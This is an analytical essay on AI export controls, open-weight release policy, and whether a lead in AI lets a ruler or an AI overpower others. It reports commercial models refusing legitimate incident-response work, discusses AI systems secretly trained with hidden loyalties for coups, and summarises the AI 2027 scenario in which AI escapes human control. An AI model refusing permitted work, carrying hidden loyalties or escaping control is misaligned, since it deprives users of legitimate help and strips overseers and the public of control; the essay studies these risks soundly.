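The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to close this route. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires suppliers to get a licence before providing advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

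Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving such companies. Software that recommends products or posts without generating content is exempt. Officials will judge other applications case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Data centres that already served these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so its details may change.

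This rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it cannot stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained. Since the best open models are Chinese, any delay would also affect people elsewhere who depend on them. The rule should have much less effect on people who only want to run a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, less than a tenth of the limit.

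The same rule abolished an American control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created the control in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it was never enforced. China has proposed the same threshold. The United States can still restrict a particular company's models by letter, as it did in June.

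### Commey's model of delay

Commey compares three groups who might want a model that its developer withholds. Well-resourced adversaries, such as state agencies or large criminal organisations, may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Dispersed defenders, such as small organisations and volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.

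The model assumes that anyone still without a substitute has a constant chance of finding one. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the share that has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

A public release makes a difference only to the remaining share, e^(−λt), who would otherwise still have nothing. Commey's example uses a rate of 0.95 for well-resourced adversaries and 0.70 for defenders.

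| Group | Rate per year | Has a substitute after one year | Would gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 0% | About 100% |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, defenders gain more from its release than well-resourced adversaries do. The adversaries gain more if the model is over 28 percent more useful to them than to defenders (0.50 / 0.39 is about 1.28). Opportunistic attackers gain the most, since they had almost no chance of finding a substitute.

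The example shows who gains access but not how much harm or good they would do with it, so it does not show that developers should publish their models. Commey adds estimates of these effects to compare four policies. Under his main assumptions, the best policy gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. Publishing at once with safeguards comes a close second, ahead of keeping the model closed. Publishing at once with minimal restrictions comes last.

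The ranking of policies depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, and permanent control in 18.3 percent. When he allowed a wider range of values, permanent control was best in 32.3 percent, nearly as often as immediate release with safeguards. These percentages depend on which combinations he chose to test, so they are not the probability that a policy is right.

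Nobody has measured the two rates, and Commey presents them only as illustrations. Commey also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that people can use a published AI model immediately. The last assumption is unrealistic for a model as large as Kimi K3. When Commey allowed for delays in putting a model to use, immediate release was better than early access for defenders only if defenders could start using the model sooner than well-resourced adversaries.

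### Rulers and political challengers

Commey writes about cyber security and does not discuss rulers or dissidents. His model can be extended to them by treating a ruler as the well-resourced group and dissidents as the dispersed one, but this requires further assumptions.

When a government restricts an AI model, a ruler whose country has a frontier developer may already have that model or a better one. The restriction then delays only his challengers. Commey describes a similar case, in which a hostile state already has a substitute, so the restriction deprives defenders of a tool without weakening that state.

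Rulers without a frontier developer can buy access, steal an AI model or ask an ally for help, but their challengers may depend almost entirely on open releases. In Commey's model, the rates for separate routes add up. If foreign open-weight models contribute 0.5 to each group's rate and China stops companies from publishing them, both rates fall by 0.5. That is a larger share of the challengers' rate if they have few other routes.

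| Group | Rate with open releases | Has a model after one year | Rate without them | Has a model after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.45 | 36% |
| Challengers | 0.70 | 50% | 0.20 | 18% |

The average wait would rise from about one year to just over two for rulers, and from about a year and a half to five years for challengers. These numbers are invented, but challengers fall further behind whenever they rely on open releases for a larger share of their access than rulers do. The assumption of independence is also weak here, because one decision in Beijing would delay both groups at once.

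A ruler's extra data and chips may also make the same model more useful to him than to his challengers. With the original rates, he would gain more from a release than they would once that advantage passed 28 percent. A government that wants to search a whole country's messages could easily have an advantage that large.

Open release most clearly helps challengers when their ruler already has strong AI, because it adds little to what he can do. If the ruler has poor technology, it could help him more than it helps them. Even a ruler with strong AI might have a better model than the one his challengers received.

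### The case for restriction

The best argument for restriction is that a government can release a withheld model later, but a developer cannot take back a dangerous one it has published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and share the altered copy, and that the developer cannot see what anyone does with it. Their warning is more credible because some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes open models. They add that the largest open models need so much computing power that this limits how many opportunistic attackers can use them, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

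Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Restricting the next model would not stop hackers from using this one, but it could keep similar attackers from getting a more capable model.

Restriction can also give defenders time, provided they use it. Suppose that selected defenders turn early access into working protection at a rate of μ a year, that adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and that the public gets the model after t years. The chance that a defender is protected before either happens is

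μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

With Commey's main values for the speed of defenders (μ = 2.5) and adversaries (λ = 0.95), a one-year head start gives defenders a 70 percent chance of success. A four-month head start, roughly the time by which open models trail the strongest ones, gives them 50 percent. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), the chance is 11 percent after a year, and a longer head start barely raises it.

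Governments can improve these odds by helping people repair their systems. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes software flaws found with AI to organisations that can fix them. The announcement included no figures on how quickly repairs followed, so it is unclear how much protection the programme provides.

### The case for openness

Open models make users less dependent on a few companies and on the governments that can give those companies orders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, it turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, only after commercial models had refused requests that contained real attack commands. Running the model on its own machines also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Commey cautions that one incident does not show how often commercial models refuse legitimate work. Developers of commercial models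 could also give vetted emergency teams special access, though a banned opposition group would probably struggle to pass the vetting.

Governments also want this independence. After the June directive, the French president warned that Europe could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny them in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies. Few countries could afford to keep building frontier models, but an open model is a much cheaper way to protect against losing access.

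Supporters of openness also point to the 1990s, when American controls failed to stop the spread of encryption. Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but much harder to create. One programmer could write PGP, while a strong new model requires a company with thousands of chips, which a government can find and regulate. The failure of encryption controls is good evidence that governments cannot suppress existing models, but they may still be able to prevent new ones.

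Developers of closed models earn more when customers have no free alternative, while other companies save money by using open ones. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance has defended open models partly because they lower costs. Neither financial interest is a good guide to what would protect people from a ruler.

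Giving defenders early access to a model and then publishing it with safeguards would partly address both concerns. Defenders would have some time to prepare, the safeguards would discourage casual attackers, and challengers would eventually have a model that nobody could withdraw. None of the controls introduced or proposed in 2026 requires a developer to publish a model after the early-access period, so challengers would still depend on companies choosing to publish.

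## Whether a lead in AI can end the pattern

Even if weaker parties keep getting good open models, a ruler with better models, more chips and a working police force might answer each countermeasure before it cost him much. The argument that AI will break the historical pattern has five premises:

1. Earlier advantages lay in particular devices, while AI also speeds up the search for answers to countermeasures.
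2. AI speeds up AI research, so a constant lag becomes a growing capability gap.
3. Whoever has more compute can run more copies of the same model.
4. Leading developers may keep their best models to themselves.
5. The leader can turn its advantage into physical control before others catch up.

### Faster answers to each countermeasure

An AI model can work on whatever problem the opponent creates next, which could shorten the time the stronger side needs to adapt. The Stinger missile, by contrast, could shoot down helicopters but could not help design the next missile.

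Suppose the stronger side takes s months to answer a countermeasure, and the weaker side then takes w months to find another. The weaker side has a working countermeasure for this share of the time:

s / (s + w)

| Who uses AI | s | w | Share of time with a working countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | 6 months | 67% |
| Only the stronger side, which becomes four times as fast | 3 months | 6 months | 33% |
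| Both, but the weaker side becomes only twice as fast | 3 months | 3 months | 50% |
| Both, and each becomes four times as fast | 3 months | 1.5 months | 67% |

The weaker side uses AI too. If AI speeds up both sides equally, the weaker side is protected for the same share of the time as before. The weaker side loses ground only if AI helps the stronger side more.

AI also speeds up only part of the work. The Pentagon already had mine-resistant vehicles in 2003, and most of the delay in getting them to Iraq came from deciding to buy them. If an answer takes four months to design and eight to approve, build and deliver, designing it ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 8.4. The premise is more convincing for software, where an answer needs little manufacturing. A ruler could also look for weaknesses in a new tool before his opponents start using it, much as a Claude model found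 the flaw in HAWK before anyone relied on that signature scheme.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The capability gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the frontier's rate of progress. If AI research keeps accelerating, the gap grows even if open models stay only four months behind. For example, if the frontier now gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that rate doubles every year, the gap at a four-month lag would grow from about 5 points to about 9 in a year.

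| Years from now | Frontier's rate of progress | Gap with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points a year | 4 points |
| 1 | 28 points a year | 8 points |
| 2 | 56 points a year | 17 points |
| 3 | 112 points a year | 33 points |

The lag could also grow if only the leader has the models that speed up research. If the leader's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year and its followers still gain 14, a four-month lag grows to eight months after one year.

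The best public data on whether progress is accelerating come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

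loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent across the three models.

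*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure exaggerates the change because the earlier period includes a long stall. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. The recent rate is nearly three times that average, but this comparison understates the change because the average includes the recent burst.

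Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

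Those capability scores have risen faster lately, but not seven times faster. Epoch AI lists a record of 144.6 in March 2025 and 158.6 in March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 in November 2026, which implies about 23 points a year since March. Three records are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest progress became about 1.5 times as fast.

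### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models and could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its backlog of ideas to chips it had not been fully using. This explanation fits Pachocki's account, and the company would eventually use up those ideas.

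The evidence from Anthropic points more towards AI as the cause of faster progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated the company and estimated that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

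Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, disputes METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI research assistants caused the second speed-up, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again then. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. This is a good reason to doubt the explanation, but it does not rule out some contribution from AI.

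The capability gap widens whenever the frontier speeds up and followers remain the same amount of time behind. How long it keeps widening depends on what caused the speedup. A backlog of human research would produce one burst of progress, while AI that keeps improving AI research could produce many.

### Enough ability and more than one leader

A growing gap in AI ability harms anyone trying to fool a government's model, because the ability required rises as that model improves, but it does not harm people who need only a fixed level of ability, such as translators of banned books.

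Several developers are also close to the frontier. Epoch AI's records show the lead passing from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in April 2025, back to Google DeepMind in November and back to OpenAI in December. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test of pretraining loss, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because both companies divided text into tokens in the same way.

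This competition makes it harder for one company to pull far ahead. It helps challengers much less if all the leading companies answer to the same government, or if none of them will serve a banned opposition group.

### More chips and more copies

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper AI does not necessarily help weaker parties catch up. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training. Chips turn the money into computation, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the computation into performance:

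performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms also let a developer build a better model on the same budget, which is the performance effect.

Suppose every tenfold increase in useful computation adds ten points of performance. A company that spends $1 billion then leads a group that spends $1 million by 30 points. If each dollar later buys ten times as much useful computation, both gain ten points and the lead stays at 30. If the company also raises its spending tenfold, its lead grows to 40. Leading companies have repeatedly made increases of this kind. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100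 million on GPT-4.

The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has almost no room to improve on it. But in a direct contest, even a small lead can bring large rewards. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit. A race to find flaws in an opponent's software is similar.

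In their basic model, people can use only the AI systems they train themselves. They recognise that published weights let others avoid the cost of training, but running the weights still takes chips. If one copy of a large open model needs eight chips, a movement with 64 chips can run eight copies, and a government with 100,000 can run 12,500. If each copy has a 0.1 percent chance per day of finding a particular flaw, the movement has a 0.8 percent chance of finding it on the first day and a 21 percent chance within a month. The government is almost certain to find it on the first day. The example exaggerates the government's advantage, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

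Ownership of compute is concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey by Pilz and three colleagues, estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they identified, and China 15 percent. Companies' share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. These shares are approximate, because the survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. On these figures, most governments own little of the world's compute and would have to rent it from companies, most of them American.

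However, a ruler does not need a large share of the world's chips to watch his own population, because small commercial models can read messages very cheaply. His opponents could use the same models, but they would not have his data. Encryption and face-to-face meetings would still protect some people, because running more copies of a model would not give him access to what they say.

### Models that stay inside the company

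On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

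Earlier reports described smaller steps in this direction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used an unreleased model heavily for coding and generating data. The company called the model one of many exploratory versions it never intends to sell. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

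These companies say they withhold models for safety and ordinary research, but withholding a model leaves its abilities in fewer hands whatever the motive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines where that could lead. Anyone seizing power has needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work.

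A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader personally. Someone could also secretly train AI systems to serve him, and an army or ministry could adopt them without knowing about that loyalty. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. This last danger depends most directly on private models, while the other two could arise even if rivals had equally good ones.

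Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers test models for hidden loyalties, that governments forbid AI systems from helping with coups, and that several institutions share access to the strongest systems. These measures would work best in a country with independent courts and a legislature. A dictator who already controls the courts and legislature could ignore the measures, although he might still fear that a foreign supplier had built a hidden loyalty into his systems.

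Commercial pressure makes it harder to keep models private. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a company cannot sell access to a model that it keeps to itself. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a large company, as the employees who spoke to Axios showed, although a leak about a model does not give anyone else its weights.

A ruler also gains nothing from a private model he cannot use. Its developer may refuse him, as Anthropic refused to let the American defence department use its models for domestic mass surveillance. But governments can pressure developers, and the June directive showed how quickly a government could change who was allowed to use a model.

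### Buterin, Kokotajlo and Davidson on a six-month lead

The most useful debate about turning an AI lead into physical control is about a scenario with no human ruler. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one ending, AI systems escape human control, build factories across the world and kill almost everyone in 2030. Whether the leader is an AI or a human, the question is whether it can overpower everyone else before they catch up.

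In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He finds this inconsistent with the scenario's premise that cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

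He applies this to the scenario's engineered pandemic. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick detection by 3 and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The individual numbers are guesses. He argues more broadly that defenses can deter an attack even if they would only partly stop it, because a powerful AI may not risk a partial failure.

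Buterin thinks defence becomes hopeless mainly when one side gets very far ahead, so he wants technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. He also says defence can succeed only if the leading side does not control all the local authorities that provide physical security, cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

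Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a rival with trustworthy AI could prepare against any particular attack, but he expects power to be too concentrated by then, because leading companies will have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too big when progress is very rapid, since the stronger AI could find a strategy the defenders had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. He thinks a country would have to withstand the leader's army of robots and drones as well as protect its power grid.

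Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems fine, because building physical infrastructure across a society takes years. Neither he nor Kokotajlo calculated how long this would take, so their disagreement is mainly one of judgement.

The disagreement depends on how quickly each side can build. Let P be the number of months the leader needs to turn its AI into physical control, L the followers' lag, and Q the number of months they then need to install defences. The leader succeeds first if

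P < L + Q

If P is 36 months, L is 6 and Q is 24, the defenders are ready after 30 months, six months before the leader. If their defences also take 36 months to build, they are ready after 42 months and the leader wins. Slow construction therefore doesn't help the defenders by itself, because it delays both sides. Davidson's reply works only if defences are quicker to build than the means of control, or if people start building them before catching up in AI.

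Some defences are probably quicker to build. An air filter takes less work than a robot factory, and people can install filters today. But some means of control also exist already, and a ruler facing his own population has most of them. He commands the police, runs the prisons and may already have cameras in every city, so his P could be short. Buterin's first condition also fails inside a dictatorship, because the ruler controls the local authorities. Buterin's argument is therefore more encouraging for independent countries than for citizens whose own government has the lead.

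### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that equal increases in investment by both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. Pilz and colleagues cite this work and emphasise how much the result varies between technologies. They say missiles are likely to favour the attacker.

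Software flaws are one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it alone has found. On average there are

100 × p × (1 − p)

of these.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
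|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |

This supports Buterin's view that very capable AI will eventually favour defence in cyber security, because developers could find nearly every flaw before releasing a program. But an attacker who needs only one flaw still has a good chance of finding a usable one until both sides are almost perfect. The calculation also assumes that both sides are equally able. If the attacker finds 99 percent of 100 flaws and the defender finds 90 percent, about ten remain usable. It further assumes that flaws are repaired immediately, whereas dissidents with old phones would be the last to benefit.

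The same reasoning does not extend easily to people in hiding. Unlike a developer, who can fix a flaw permanently, a fugitive has to avoid detection every day, and each additional camera or informer raises the risk. More investment by both sides could therefore secure dissidents' software while making it harder for them to move around. Investment could still help people hide in some places, as Hamas's tunnels helped its fighters hide from overhead cameras.

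### How quickly institutions can use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to doubt that a lead in AI would quickly bring control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change, and they expect it to take decades in many areas, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity, for example, substantially raised factories' productivity only after owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around it.

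Individuals have adopted AI much faster than that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use had spread faster than use of the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Widespread use of chatbots is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about how deeply institutions change.

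Evidence from AI companies is more relevant because they have strong reasons to adopt their own products quickly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In real work, the models completed much shorter tasks than benchmarks and forecasts such as *AI 2027* implied. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly than forecast.

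That supports slow diffusion, but mathematics is a counterexample. Pachocki describes OpenAI staff watching solutions to long-standing open problems arrive one after another in a single chat thread. A proof needs no new factory, and a checker can confirm it without waiting for an organisation to change. Police work is an intermediate case because software can flag a suspect in seconds, but somebody has to supply the records, check the result and make the arrest.

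Governments also have a mixed record of adapting. Ukraine and Russia have changed their drones every few months under the pressure of war, but American bases in the Gulf still lacked cheap defences in 2026 after years of warnings. Iran has struggled to build the domestic network that would make its internet shutdowns less damaging. A frightened ruler might adopt AI faster than most businesses, but would still have to work through ministries that may be slow, corrupt or afraid to report bad results.

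AI can also help a ruler stay in power before it spreads through the whole economy, as long as the police, the security service and the army have it. Slow adoption elsewhere would leave him dependent on workers and taxpayers, who could strike or refuse to cooperate, but he might still be able to use AI to find the people who would organise a strike.

### Which premises carry the argument

The fifth premise is essential, because the leader cannot coerce anyone with an advantage that stays in a data centre. What else the argument needs depends on whom the leader wants to control.

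The second premise matters most because the leader would need a large and growing advantage to dominate other countries. There is good evidence that progress has sped up, but whether AI caused most of the speed-up is disputed, and several companies are still close in capability. Private models could add months to the lag, which would matter a great deal if Kokotajlo is right about six months, but much less if Davidson is right that physical control takes years and defences are quicker to build.

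A ruler who wants to control his own population may not need better models than his opponents, because he has more data and more chips. The domestic argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which has better support than the second. Chinese police hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, and language models can do far more of the desk work.

The first premise adds less than it seems to, because challengers can also use AI to find new countermeasures. It matters when the ruler's models, data or chips make him faster than the challengers, which the second, third and fourth premises cover.

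A ruler who uses AI against opponents at home still depends on people. Cameras and language models can identify an opponent, but in every case so far people have made the arrests and guarded the prisons. Drones can already kill without a soldier nearby, but people still have to build, launch and maintain them. No ruler has yet replaced a whole police force or army with machines, so nobody knows how long that would take or whether the people being replaced would allow it.
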